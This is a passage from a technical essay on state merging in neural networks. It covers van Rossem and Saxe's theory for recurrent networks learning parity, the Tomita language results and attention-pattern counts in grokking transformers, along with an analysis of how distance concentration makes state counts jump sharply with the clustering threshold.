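The same inequality implies that mergers need enough data and small enough initial weights. To test this, they trained networks across a range of dataset sizes and initial weight scales. Every network fitted its training data, but the results fall into two regions with a sharp boundary. With too little data or initial weights that are too large, the automaton remains a complete tree, and accuracy on 100-symbol sequences stays at chance (0.5). With enough data and small enough initial weights, the number of states falls and accuracy jumps to 1.0.

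This experiment is better evidence for the theory than the agreement of merged pairs, because fitting the data did not force the result. Two networks with zero training error can be on opposite sides of the boundary. The theory correctly predicts which changes help, but it can't predict where the boundary will be because C is unknown. Each accuracy figure comes from only 30 test sequences, which is enough to distinguish guessing from success but not to rule out occasional errors.

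### The states that remain

The learned automaton still has far more than the two states parity requires. The merger condition explains some of the extra states, because agreeing pairs of short sequences have a positive A_high and stay apart. It doesn't explain why some pairs above the length limit also failed to merge. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest these pairs never came close enough during training for the effect to occur.

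A network can generalise with such redundant states because it only needs enough mergers to stop the tree from growing. Ten-symbol sequences have to share states with shorter ones, but two short sequences with the same parity can keep separate vectors indefinitely without causing an error.

Van Rossem and Saxe reduced the final automaton to two states with Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard minimisation method. The algorithm starts with two groups, one for states that output 0 and one for states that output 1. It then splits any group whose members are sent to different groups by the same symbol, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. A correct parity automaton needs no splits, because a 0 keeps every state in its group and a 1 sends every state to the other group.

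The reduction confirms that the extracted automaton computes parity. It merges the redundant states only in the researcher's description, and the network still has a separate vector for each of them.

### How long a merger takes

The model also gives the distance at each moment of training. For an agreeing pair, van Rossem and Saxe derive

‖d(t)‖² = A_high / (1 + (A_high/‖d(0)‖² − 1) · e^(−A_high·t/(2Nτ_y)))

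They say this decays to A_high, which is right only when A_high is positive. A squared distance can't be negative, and the formula tends to zero when A_high is negative.

The formula has a consequence for state counting that they do not draw. Write a for the size of a negative A_high, so that A_high = −a, and write λ for a/(2Nτ_y). The solution becomes

‖d(t)‖² = a / ((1 + a/‖d(0)‖²) · e^(λt) − 1)

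The right side is positive at every finite time, so the two vectors get closer and closer without ever becoming identical. Once the distance is small, its square shrinks by the same fraction in each unit of time, which is exponential decay. A counting procedure records a merger when the distance falls below the threshold ε. Setting ‖d(t)‖² equal to ε² and solving for t gives

t(ε) = (1/λ) · ln[(1 + a/ε²) / (1 + a/‖d(0)‖²)]

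When ε² is much smaller than a, this time grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, so making the threshold ten times stricter delays the recorded merger by about 4.6/λ, however strict it already was.

The table applies this to three agreeing pairs, each starting at a distance of 1. Time is in units of 2Nτ_y.

| A_high | Time to reach ε = 0.1 | Time to reach ε = 0.01 | Time to reach ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
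| −1 | 3.9 | 8.5 | 13.1 |
| 0 | 99 | 9,999 | 999,999 |
| 0.0025 | 114 | never | never |

For the pair with A_high = −1, the threshold affects when the states merge but has little effect on whether they merge during a long training run. At A_high = 0, exactly on the boundary, the decay is no longer exponential, and making the threshold ten times smaller makes the merger take about a hundred times longer. The pair with A_high = 0.0025 settles at a distance of 0.05, so it eventually counts as one state with a threshold of 0.1 but always counts as two with a threshold of 0.01.

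A recurrent network's count should therefore be fairly stable for pairs well inside the merging region, if training continues long enough. The number of redundant states, however, can depend on ε even at the end of training, because agreeing pairs with a positive A_high settle at many different distances, and more of them fall within a larger threshold.

### Why agreeing pairs first move apart

In the model so far, the distance between an agreeing pair can only shrink. But in the experiment, the automaton first grows into a full tree, which requires agreeing pairs to separate, and then contracts.

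Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the separation to unequal speeds. Early in training, both hidden states move in directions that improve their outputs, and for an agreeing pair these directions are roughly the same. If one state moves faster, the gap widens. The first model can't represent this because it describes everything relative to the pair's moving midpoint.

They therefore built a second model with a fixed reference point for the linear approximation. It tracks nine quantities, and they solved it numerically. When the two hidden states have different effective learning rates, an agreeing pair moves apart at first and then merges, while a disagreeing pair only moves apart. When the rates are equal, an agreeing pair never moves apart.

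The rates can differ because sequences differ in length. The network applies the same weights n times to compute the hidden state of an n-symbol sequence, and each application contributes to the gradient, so the effective learning rate should be roughly proportional to n. The hidden state of a ten-symbol sequence would move about five times as fast as that of a two-symbol sequence. If the shorter sequence's state moved by 1 unit, the longer one's would move by about 5, and the gap between them could grow by about 4.

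Van Rossem and Saxe found the expected pattern in the trained network. Among pairs that eventually merged, first moving apart by at least ten times the merging threshold was more common when the two sequences differed more in length. They also separately counted the agreeing and disagreeing pairs that were further apart than the threshold at each point in training, and found that agreeing pairs accounted for the later fall in the number of states. This evidence supports the explanation, but they didn't directly change the learning rates of individual sequences, so length could affect separation in some other way.

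Because of the initial separation, the formula for merging time from the model with a moving midpoint also applies, at best, only to the final approach. Its initial values must then be the distance and steepness at the start of that approach. The formula can't predict how many epochs a pair will take to merge from the beginning of training.

### The assumptions behind the theory

The theory leaves out much of what happens in a real network. It assumes that training can adjust each hidden state and each output map independently, although they share weights. It also assumes that the two sequences have matching continuations in the data, that all output maps learn at the same rate, and that the hidden states move only along the line between them. The theory treats training as continuous, but van Rossem and Saxe trained the actual network in discrete steps on batches of 128 sequences, which adds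 noise. They also ignore how all the other hidden states affect the pair, though they acknowledge that these global effects may matter.

They checked the linear approximation directly, because pairs that first move apart might leave the region where it holds. For 100 random pairs, they compared the linear term in the output map with the next term, which measures curvature. The approximation worsened as pairs separated, but for pairs that later merged, the linear term remained on average at least ten times larger than the curvature term.

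The theory doesn't depend on parity or on a particular activation function (the rule that each unit applies to its weighted input), so the same pattern should appear with other tasks and activation functions. Van Rossem and Saxe repeated the experiments on tasks defined by random automata with between one and seven states. They show one example in detail, in which the automaton the network learned reduces to the task's automaton, and describe the other results as qualitatively similar. The original experiments used the activation function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. When Van Rossem and Saxe replaced it with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which keeps every value between −1 and 1, the count again rose and fell. Adding a sudden jump to the output map, which breaks the assumption of continuity, made the process noisier but didn't prevent it.

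These checks suggest that merging isn't peculiar to one task or type of unit, but they don't measure how reliably it occurs. Van Rossem and Saxe give no success rate for the random tasks. They also started with smaller weights than in the main experiment, a quarter of the scale for the random tasks and a tenth for the tanh network. This fits the prediction that mergers need small initial weights, but it also means the conditions favoured merging.

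### Do merged vectors stay together?

The theory describes how the distance between two hidden states changes over training. A count also depends on how hidden states change as the trained network reads a sequence, and Kolen objected that further symbols could move nearby states apart.

Recent experiments show that a trained network can instead pull such vectors together. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, trained recurrent networks on sequences of up to 60 symbols and tested them on up to 1,000. Their hardest main task was to track the order of three objects as each symbol rearranged them, which requires six states. After 20 symbols, they added random noise to the hidden state and compared the result with an undisturbed run on the same symbols. In a tanh network, the difference shrank by several orders of magnitude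 within tens of steps.

The tanh network also kept its accuracy at 90% or higher up to 1,000 symbols, as did a version with ReLU units. Chung and colleagues report the best result from a search over settings and three random seeds, so their figures show what such networks can achieve rather than what a typical training run will produce.

They contrast these networks with affine ones, in which each symbol multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. An affine network can't both preserve its states exactly and correct errors between them. When a sequence of symbols should return every state to where it started, the combined affine map must leave those states fixed. It then also fixes every point on the line through any two of them, so a hidden state that has drifted along that line stays there, and further small errors can accumulate.

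Parity is a weak test of error correction, as Chung and colleagues point out. Suppose a network represents Even as 1 and Odd as −1, and reverses the sign of its hidden state whenever it reads a 1. If noise changes the hidden state from 1 to 1.1, it then alternates between 1.1 and −1.1. The error of 0.1 never disappears, yet the sign always gives the correct answer. Several affine networks in their experiments reached 1,000 symbols on parity, but most of them failed much earlier on the task with three objects.

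The parity network's accuracy at 10,000 symbols is therefore weaker evidence of stable states than it seems, since a network could achieve it without bringing nearby vectors together. The ReLU result on the harder task makes correction plausible in van Rossem and Saxe's network, but they did not test for correction by disturbing the network's hidden states.

### Earlier evidence from the Tomita languages

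Three years before the parity study, Merrill and Tsilivis saw redundant states disappear as training continued. They trained tanh networks with 100 units on the seven Tomita languages, using 100,000 strings of 100 symbols for each language. All the networks reached 100% accuracy, including on strings longer than those in training.

They then tried to recover the smallest automaton for each language from 300 short strings. They made five attempts per language and drew new strings each time.

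| Language | Accepted strings | States in the smallest automaton | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only a's | 1 | every run |
| 2 | ab repeated any number of times | 2 | every run |
| 3 | an odd run of a's is always followed by an even run of b's | 4 | every run |
| 4 | no three a's in a row | 3 | every run |
| 5 | even numbers of both a's and b's | 4 | every run |
| 6 | the numbers of a's and b's leave the same remainder when divided by 3 | 3 | every run |
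| 7 | b's, then a's, then b's, then a's, with any of these runs possibly empty | 4 | 3 of 5 runs |

Language 4 is the three-zeros task with different symbols. It has three states here rather than four because Merrill and Tsilivis don't count the state for strings that the automaton has permanently rejected.

In the runs that missed the exact automaton for language 7, the extracted machine still matched the network on nearly all test strings, and mean accuracy over the five runs was 99.62%. The k-means baseline recovered the other six languages, but for language 7 it produced a single state and reached only about 57% accuracy. The network itself was accurate, so the baseline's low score came from the extraction rather than from poor learning. The five runs varied only the strings used for extraction, so they don't show how much the count would differ between separately trained networks.

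The networks reached 100% accuracy within one or two epochs, but Merrill and Tsilivis trained them for about 20 more. The finding most relevant to the parity experiment is that, for the first six languages, the count before minimisation tended to keep falling during this extra training, with some abrupt upward spikes. For language 6, the network had 100% accuracy after both 2 and 20 epochs, but far fewer strings were needed to extract the correct automaton after 20. Merrill and Tsilivis called this process implicit merging.

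They suggested that it might result from saturation. As the weights grow, a tanh unit's output approaches −1 or 1, and hidden states that differed slightly can end up at the same combination of extreme values. This may well contribute in tanh networks. But ReLU units have no upper limit, and states also merged in van Rossem and Saxe's ReLU network, so saturation of this kind can't be the whole explanation.

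The 2025 study by Van Rossem and Saxe added a mechanism for merging that doesn't depend on saturation. It also gave a condition for when merging should occur and tested it by varying the data and initial weights. Van Rossem and Saxe merged states by distance alone and checked agreement afterwards, whereas Merrill and Tsilivis used an output check that guaranteed some of that agreement in advance.

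The mergers also happen at different times in the studies. In the parity network, the count fell as the network began to generalise to longer sequences. In the Tomita networks, the count kept falling after they could already handle longer strings. These results are compatible because generalisation requires only the mergers that close off the tree, and later mergers can remove redundant states without changing any output. A falling count therefore does not by itself show that a network is becoming more accurate.

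The 2025 experiment also recorded an increase in the number of states before the decline. Merrill and Tsilivis reported only a decline, but their networks had processed 100,000 strings by the end of the first epoch and were already close to perfect accuracy. Any earlier increase could have ended before they first counted the states.

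## What do the counts show in transformers?

The evidence for transformers is more limited. Van Rossem and Saxe repeated the count on a single-layer transformer and found that the number of states rose and then fell in its attention patterns but not in its hidden layer. They trained it on subtraction modulo 96, a task from research on grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. They recorded the losses and state counts every 250 epochs.

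The network began to generalise much more smoothly than the parity network had. Modular addition tends to give a sharper transition, so the experiment was also run on that task.

| Part of the network | Task | State count during training |
|---|---|---|
| Attention matrix | subtraction | rises, then falls |
| Attention matrix | addition | rises, then falls |
| Hidden layer | subtraction | no clear fall |
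| Hidden layer | addition | keeps rising |
| Values | subtraction | some merging, less clear than in attention |
| Keys | subtraction | no merging |

The attention curves resemble the parity curve, but their two phases may not mean what they did in the parity experiment, where the count rose while the network was fitting its training data. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a comparable transformer on addition modulo 97. Every run that went on to generalise had fitted its training examples within 250 steps, which is at most 250 epochs because each step used the whole training set. If van Rossem and Saxe's network memorised as quickly, it had finished before their first measurement after the start, and memorisation would not explain a rise over several measurements.

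Van Rossem and Saxe also don't report whether the merged inputs were agreeing pairs, a check that would be far more informative here than for parity. Subtraction problems have a fixed length, so two of them agree whenever they have the same answer. Each of the 96 answers belongs to 96 problems, so only about 1% of all pairs agree, compared with about half in the parity task. If most merged pairs had the same answer, chance could not explain it.

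### Merging without a recurrent map

If two sequences lead a recurrent network to the same hidden state, their hidden states will remain identical as long as the same symbols follow. This isn't guaranteed for the vectors in a transformer. Suppose a transformer produces identical vectors at the last positions of the parity sequences 1 and 1011. When another symbol arrives, the network computes a new vector by attending to all the earlier positions, one in the first case and four in the second. The keys and values at those positions can differ, so the new vectors can differ too. They are guaranteed to match only if everything the network can still attend to is equivalent for the two sequences, and comparing single vectors doesn't test this.

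Mergers have even less of a role in the subtraction task, because no further symbols follow the problem and so there are no transitions to close off. Generalisation here means answering new problems of the same length. A transformer could do this while giving every problem its own hidden vector, as long as the output layer maps each vector to the right answer. A hidden-layer count that never falls is therefore compatible with perfect generalisation. For parity, van Rossem and Saxe cite earlier findings that transformers generalise to somewhat longer sequences but not to arbitrary lengths.

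### Shortcuts through an automaton

A transformer can also compute an automaton's answer without passing through the automaton's states one at a time. Each input symbol acts as a map from states to states. In parity, 0 leaves each state unchanged and 1 swaps the two. Combining two neighbouring maps gives another map, so a network can combine the maps for eight symbols into four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of eight steps.

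Liu, Ash and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023) that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton by combining its transitions in pairs, using a number of layers that grows logarithmically with sequence length. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough. They also found that ordinary training can produce such shortcuts, although the learned solutions were brittle on unfamiliar inputs. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Guo and Andreas found a mechanism close to this pairwise scheme in language models trained to track the order of shuffled objects.

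In a transformer that has learned a shortcut, a middle-layer vector may represent the combined effect of a block of symbols, which is a map from each starting state to an ending state. An automaton with n states allows up to nⁿ such maps, so a task that needs four states could require as many as 256 distinct vectors in a middle layer. A count of 256 would therefore not be evidence of memorisation.

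Researchers can still extract an automaton from a transformer, but usually with a different method. Adriaensen and Maene did so in *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers* (2024) with an extension of L*, an algorithm that builds an automaton from a model's answers to chosen strings. L* finds each transition by querying the model on a longer string, so it doesn't need a recurrent map inside the network.

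### What two inputs with the same attention pattern have in common

The attention count is easier to interpret after working out what an attention pattern can depend on. In Mehendale and Chopra's network, the input is two numbers followed by an equals sign, and the network gives its answer at the equals sign. The attention layer compares a vector from that position, called the query, with the key at each position to get a score. In a single layer, the query is the same for every problem because the last symbol never changes. Each key depends only on the symbol and its place. The score of the first number is therefore a single value u(a), and the score of the second is a single value v(b). The attention weights on the two numbers are

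w₁ = eᵘ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eᵘ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eᵛ⁽ᵇ⁾ + C), w₂ = eᵛ⁽ᵇ⁾ / (eᵘ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eᵛ⁽ᵇ⁾ + C)

where C is the constant contribution of the fixed symbols. The rest of the weight goes to those symbols. Dividing w₁ by this remainder gives eᵘ⁽ᵃ⁾/C, so the weights determine u(a), and in the same way they determine v(b). Two problems have exactly the same weights only if their first numbers have the same score and their second numbers do too.

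Mergers of this kind can't group problems strictly by answer. For example, 5 − 3 and 10 − 8 both equal 2. If they have the same attention weights, then 5 and 10 have the same score as the first number, and 3 and 8 have the same score as the second. But then 5 − 8 and 10 − 3 also have those weights, and their answers modulo 96 are 93 and 7. The group therefore contains problems with different answers, whereas every merged pair in the parity network had the same answer. The argument is weaker for approximate mergers if almost no weight goes to the fixed symbols, because the weights then depend mainly on the difference between u(a) and v(b).

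If the first numbers have g distinct scores and the second numbers have h, there are g × h attention patterns at the equals sign. With 96 distinct scores in each place, there are 9,216 patterns. If each place drops to 10 distinct scores, only 100 patterns remain. A modest simplification in how the network scores individual numbers can greatly reduce the number of attention patterns.

The same reasoning could explain why attention patterns merged while keys did not. With a fixed query, an attention head (one of the parallel attention computations in a layer) uses only the part of each key that lies along that query, so two keys can be far apart in every other direction and still get the same score. But values carry the numbers themselves to the output. If all problems had the same attention pattern, the values would have to keep all 96 numbers distinct in each place. Otherwise, the network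 could not distinguish 5 − b from 10 − b.

This analysis applies to van Rossem and Saxe's transformer if it also gives its answer at a fixed final symbol, but they don't say whether it does. Their attention matrix may have included rows for other positions. In a single-layer network that answers only at the last position, those rows don't affect the answer, but they could still raise or lower the count.

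### One attention pattern can be enough

An experiment by Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, suggests that a single attention pattern for all inputs is enough for modular arithmetic. They trained a one-layer transformer with one attention head on addition modulo 113 and compared its attention with an ideal "oracle" pattern, which splits the weight equally between the two numbers and ignores the other symbols. On average over five runs, most of the gap between the two patterns closed before test accuracy rose.

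They explain why attention to both numbers is necessary. If two problems differ in only one number, the attention layer can distinguish them only through the weight it gives that number. Let h and h′ be the vectors that the layer passes on for the two problems, and α and α′ the weights on the differing number. Then

‖h − h′‖ ≤ (α + α′)Δ

where Δ is the largest distance between a value vector for that number and the weighted average of the other value vectors. When both weights are small, the two vectors are nearly identical. The next part of the network, called the feed-forward layer, would then have to magnify a tiny difference to give two different answers. A layer with limited weights can't do that.

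Hidajat and colleagues tested this by controlling the attention directly while keeping the overall size of the feed-forward weights fixed. The network generalised perfectly with the oracle pattern, but test accuracy stayed at chance when they forced attention onto the other symbols. That failure is almost guaranteed, since such a network receives little or no information about the numbers it has to add.

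In the successful run, the oracle pattern is the same for every problem, so an attention count at the equals sign would give one state at any threshold. If the misdirected attention was also the same for every problem, its count would also be one, and the count couldn't distinguish a network that attends to the right symbols from one that attends to the wrong ones.

These results suggest one explanation for a fall in the attention count during grokking. As attention settles on an equal split between the two numbers, the patterns for different problems become more alike and merge. According to Hidajat and colleagues, this happens late because the feed-forward layer memorises the training data first. The loss is then almost zero, so attention receives very little gradient until weight decay has weakened the memorised solution by shrinking all the weights slightly at each step. If this explanation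 is right, attention patterns should merge before the network generalises. Van Rossem and Saxe plot their counts alongside the losses but don't measure which changes first.

### Could the architecture or weight decay explain the fall?

Attention can look simple even in a network that has not generalised. Mehendale and Chopra trained transformers with four attention heads, including seven runs that memorised their training data but had not generalised after 25,000 steps. For each weight matrix, they counted the directions that carry 99% of its squared size. A low count means that the matrix's output depends mostly on a few independent directions in its input.

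| Weight matrix | Directions, runs that generalised (mean) | Directions, runs that only memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 4.0 | 4 |
| Key | 4.0 | 4, or 18–19 with the weakest weight decay |
| Value | 24.3 | 30–31 |
| Attention output | 21.3 | 42–52 |
| Feed-forward input | 18.1 | 68–84 |
| Feed-forward output | 11.8 | 61–79 |
| Final output layer | 23.8 | 62–73 |

The query matrix has four directions in every run, one for each head. Mehendale and Chopra attribute this to the architecture. Only the attention pattern at the equals sign affects the answer, so each head needs just one query vector, and training changes its query and key matrices along only one direction. Someone who looked only at the runs that generalised could easily mistake this structure for a sign of generalisation.

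The same constraint limits how attention patterns can vary, but it can't by itself make the count rise and then fall, because the architecture doesn't change during training. It also limits the number of directions rather than the number of groups, so a head with one query direction can still give all 96 numbers different scores.

Weight decay could lower the count even if the network has learned nothing new. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so halving both the query and key matrices reduces every score to a quarter. The scores of different numbers then move closer together, and the attention patterns merge. The key matrices in the table also suggest this kind of effect. At the weakest setting, weight decay alone would leave about 8% of each initial weight after 25,000 steps, and Mehendale and Chopra attribute the 18 or 19 remaining directions to this leftover randomness.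 At three times that setting, less than 0.1% would remain, and the key matrix has four directions although the network still doesn't generalise. Van Rossem and Saxe don't report the weight decay of their transformer.

Separating these explanations would require counting attention states in transformers that memorise without generalising. If the count fell there too, weight decay or the architecture would be the more likely cause. If it fell only in networks that generalise, the case for a connection between the falling count and generalisation would be much stronger. Van Rossem and Saxe ran the equivalent comparison for recurrent networks when they varied the data and initial weights, but they report none for transformers.

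### Simpler networks without fewer hidden states

The hidden-layer count seems to conflict with other research, which finds that transformers become simpler as they grok. In the table above, the two kinds of run differ most in the feed-forward and output layers, rather than in the query and key matrices. Mehendale and Chopra also measured how many directions of a matrix the network needs to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values. It needed 27 to 53, depending on the matrix, about 3,000 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, and 9 to 14 by 3,000 steps afterwards.

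But a network can use fewer directions without having fewer states. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97, including subtraction. The vectors that represent the input numbers first spread out as the network memorised, then contracted onto a ring. A ring lies in two dimensions, but the 97 numbers keep separate places on it, so a strict threshold would still count 97 states. The hidden vectors in van Rossem and Saxe's transformer could likewise have become more orderly without merging.

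Zhang and colleagues also measured which attention heads affect the answer. They took the activation of a single head from one problem, inserted it into the network's computation for another, and measured how far the output moved towards the first problem's answer. After 1,000 steps, when the network had only memorised, the influential heads were scattered across all the layers. After 100,000 steps they were concentrated in the first and last thirds of the network, and skipping attention in the middle third barely affected accuracy. A count of attention patterns would not show this change, because it includes every difference between patterns, whether or not the difference affects the answer.

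The timing of these changes is also evidence against the idea that simplification causes generalisation. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, test accuracy reached 95% between 6,500 and 21,000 steps, and the feed-forward input matrix simplified fastest about 900 steps after that, on average. When they limited that matrix to fewer directions from the start, the network did not generalise sooner on average than a control with the same structure and no limit. They conclude that this kind of compression is a signature of grokking rather than its cause.

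Nobody has run a comparable intervention on the number of attention states. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest only that merging attention patterns may play a role similar to merging hidden states in recurrent networks, and they leave open how a transformer could build an algorithm from such mergers.

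## Why can the count jump from one state to every possible state?

The transformer counts depend heavily on the merging threshold. Van Rossem and Saxe report that any significantly larger or smaller value gave either one state or all possible states at every epoch, so the attention count rose and fell only within a limited range of thresholds. They don't explain why, and they don't report which thresholds they tried or whether the result applied to the hidden layer, the attention matrix or both. The geometry of activation vectors could explain the result in several ways, none of which they tested. One possible explanation is distance concentration, the tendency of distances between random points in many dimensions to be nearly equal.

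### Why random distances become nearly equal

Suppose x and y are independent random points with d coordinates, and each coordinate follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ². Their squared distance is a sum of d terms:

‖x − y‖² = (x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x_d − y_d)²

Each difference has variance 2σ², so each squared difference has mean 2σ² and variance 8σ⁴. The sum has mean 2dσ² and standard deviation σ²√(8d). The mean grows in proportion to d, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root, because large and small terms partly cancel out. Dividing the standard deviation by twice the typical distance converts it from squared distances to distances:

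mean distance ≈ σ√(2d), standard deviation ≈ σ²√(8d) / (2σ√(2d)) = σ

Extra dimensions therefore make the distances longer without making them vary more. At d = 512, the number of dimensions van Rossem and Saxe kept after PCA, the mean distance is about 32σ and the standard deviation is about 1σ, or 3% of the mean. At d = 2, the standard deviation is 52% of the mean.

Published examples fit this pattern. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) reports 10,000 distances between Gaussian points in 300 dimensions. Most are around 25 and none is below 20, while the formula predicts a mean of 24.5 for σ = 1. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) shows the effect already in 50 dimensions. For 10,000 random points in a unit cube, the median distance to the nearest neighbour is 1.97, more than two-thirds of the mean distance of 2.87.

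*Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024) proves that the relative gap between the largest and smallest distances tends to zero as the dimension grows. But the proof assumes a fixed number of points, and its upper bound on the gap grows with roughly the square of that number. For 9,216 points in 512 dimensions, the bound is close to a million. This is too loose to show whether a state count would jump from one state to every possible state, so that has to be calculated directly.

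### 9,216 random points in 512 dimensions

Van Rossem and Saxe's subtraction task has 9,216 possible problems. If each had an independent Gaussian vector in 512 dimensions, the distribution of distances between the vectors would give the expected values below. These values are calculated for random points, not measured from the transformer.

| Threshold ε | Pairs closer than ε | Points with no other point closer than ε |
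|---|---|---|
| 26σ | almost certainly none | 9,216 |
| 27σ | 6 | about 9,200 |
| 28σ | 1,000 | 8,300 |
| 29σ | 52,000 | 2,700 |
| 30σ | 960,000 | 80 |
| 31σ | 6.9 million | almost certainly none |

The closest two points are typically about 26.6σ apart, so any smaller threshold gives a count of 9,216, one for each possible state. Single linkage merges points through chains of short steps, and at about 30.8σ it connects the last point, leaving a single state. Increasing the threshold by 16% therefore takes the count from 9,216 to one.

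Chains of close pairs make the points collapse into one state at a lower threshold. At 29σ, about 0.1% of pairs are close enough to merge directly, but 71% of the points belong to at least one such pair. By 31σ, chains connect all the points, although 84% of pairs are still further apart than the threshold. If all the members of a state had to lie within ε of each other, merging the points into a single state would require a threshold of about 37.6σ, the distance between the furthest pair.

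The chains run mainly through points near the centre of the cloud. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* explains that a point slightly closer to the mean than most becomes the nearest neighbour of many others, and is called a hub. At a threshold of 28σ, a typical point has about a 1.5% chance of having any neighbour within range, while a point at the edge of the innermost 2% has nearly two on average. As the threshold rises further, outer points join the same central group.

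A procedure that compares each vector with a fixed representative would merge states more gradually. At 31σ, an average representative covers only about a sixth of the points, so several dozen states would remain, whereas single linkage leaves only one.

### How many dimensions the vectors really use

Activation vectors rarely vary equally in all directions. If λ stands for the variance along each principal direction, the same derivation gives

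mean distance ≈ √(2Σλ), standard deviation ≈ √(Σλ²/Σλ)

The relative spread is therefore 1/√(2D), where D = (Σλ)²/Σλ² is the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions. D equals d when all the variances are equal and falls towards one as a single direction dominates. If ten of 512 directions have 100 times the variance of the others, D is only about 22 and the spread is 15%, compared with 3% when all the variances are equal.

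The next table compares clouds of 9,216 points that vary equally in 2, 22 or 512 directions. The last column divides the closest distance by the cutoff van Rossem and Saxe used for the initial transformer, which is 1.25 times the furthest distance.

| Directions | Relative spread | Closest pair | Furthest pair | Closest distance as a fraction of the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 0.00026σ | 8.5σ | about 1/41,000 |
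| 22 | 15% | 2.1σ | 12.6σ | about 1/8 |
| 512 | 3% | 26.6σ | 37.6σ | 57% |

If the points vary in 512 directions, reducing the cutoff by less than half separates all of them, but if they vary in only two, the cutoff has to be tens of thousands of times smaller. Distance concentration therefore explains the reported sensitivity only if the vectors vary in many directions, and van Rossem and Saxe don't report how the variance was distributed across directions.

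This explanation fits the hidden layer better than the attention matrix. If the transformer gives its answer at a fixed final symbol, each attention head's weights there depend on just two scores, so even four heads would have only eight scores in total. With so few dimensions, the count from random scores would change gradually across a wide range of thresholds. If the attention count also jumped, something else probably caused it, unless the tested thresholds were very far apart.

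The hidden vectors aren't independent either, because the 9,216 problems are built from the same 96 numbers. A slightly more realistic model gives each number one random vector as the first input and another as the second, then adds the two vectors for each problem, so it uses only 192 random vectors. Problems with the same first or second number differ only in the vector for the other number, so they merge first.

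In this model, if each number's vector has variance σ² in each of 512 directions, states begin to merge at a threshold of about 28σ, and only one state remains at about 31.5σ. This range is even narrower than for independent points. The count is roughly the number of groups among the first inputs multiplied by the number among the second inputs, so halving both numbers cuts the count to a quarter.

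### Real clusters should produce a plateau

The count would behave differently if the problems formed well-separated groups. Suppose there were 96 groups of 96 problems, one group for each answer, making 9,216 problems in total. The group centres are random points with variance σ² in each of 512 directions, and the members of each group scatter around its centre with a standard deviation of 0.1σ in each direction.

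Distances within a group are then about 3.2σ, and distances between groups are about 32σ. The single-linkage count falls from 9,216 to 96 as the threshold rises from about 2.7σ to 3.2σ. It stays at 96 while the threshold increases almost ninefold, to about 28σ, and then falls to one by about 31σ. Distance concentration makes both falls abrupt.

*The Exploitation of Distance Distributions for Clustering* (2021) also notes that the usual concentration result doesn't apply when the distribution of distances has several separate peaks. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) points out that finding all the members of a point's cluster is meaningful in such data, even though finding its single nearest neighbour may not be.

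The reported jump is therefore evidence against widely separated groups, at least at the thresholds van Rossem and Saxe tried, but it doesn't rule out groups that lie closer together. If the longest necessary link inside any group is 32 units and the shortest link between groups is 36, every threshold above 32 and up to 36 gives the right groups. The top of that range is only 12.5% above the bottom, so a researcher who changes the threshold by a quarter each time could easily miss it.

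Near-equal distances can still contain useful information. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) describes noisy data in which the relative difference between the nearest and furthest distances tends to zero as the dimension grows. In some of these cases, a noisy point's nearest neighbour is still very probably its true neighbour. Whether it is depends on how fast the real differences grow compared with the noise, which can't be determined from the relative spread alone.

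The count can also jump from one to every possible state when a representation is very orderly, even in few dimensions. Zhang and colleagues found that their transformer eventually arranged the input numbers on a ring. If 96 numbers are evenly spaced around a circle of radius R, every neighbouring pair is about 0.065R apart. The single-linkage count is therefore 96 for thresholds below that distance and one for thresholds above it.

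The count can also jump this way for whole problems. If the first and second numbers each have their own ring, in separate directions of the space, the 9,216 problems form a regular grid. Neighbouring problems are again 0.065R apart, so the count jumps directly from 9,216 to one. This jump is sharper than the one for random points, even though the grid has a simple structure that a network could use for modular arithmetic. A sharp jump is therefore not evidence that the network has merely memorised its inputs.

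Rings can't explain the jump at the start of training, when the weights are random. But van Rossem and Saxe's result covers every epoch, and the cause could have changed during training. The count could be sensitive to the threshold because of concentration early on and regular spacing later.

### A first count fixed at one

Van Rossem and Saxe set their transformer cutoff at 1.25 times the largest initial distance between vectors, so the first count had to be one. It would have been one even if the initial vectors had formed 50 well-separated clusters.

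The reported flip to all possible states at the first checkpoint can happen only if no pair of vectors is closer than the smaller threshold. If that threshold was half the chosen cutoff, the closest initial pair was at least 62.5% as far apart as the furthest pair. That would be strong evidence of concentration, since the ratio for random points in 512 dimensions is about 71%. But if "significantly smaller" meant a thousandth of the cutoff, the closest pair could have been only 0.125% as far apart as the furthest. The two cases can't be distinguished without knowing the thresholds.

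The later counts depend on which distances have crossed a fixed length, 1.25 times the largest initial distance between any two vectors. Single linkage gives more than one state only if some group is at least that far from all the others. A count above one therefore shows that some vectors have moved further apart than any pair was at the start, but not whether they have formed a new arrangement or the whole cloud has grown.

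For the random cloud in 512 dimensions, the initial cutoff would be about 47σ. If every vector then moved away from the centre by the same factor, the count would stay at one until the cloud had grown by about 53%, and would reach 9,216 at about 77%. Shrinking the cloud back to its original size would return the count to one, so the curve would rise and fall without any change in the vectors' relative positions.

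This kind of growth is plausible for attention patterns. Patterns for different inputs move apart as the attention scores grow, and weight decay can later bring them back together. With a fixed cutoff, the count would rise as the patterns separate and fall if they converge again.

The hidden layer's vectors have less room to grow overall, because van Rossem and Saxe recorded them after normalisation. They can't all become longer unless the layer's learned scaling factors grow, but they can still spread out if they initially point in similar directions and later turn away from each other.

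### The control for overall contraction

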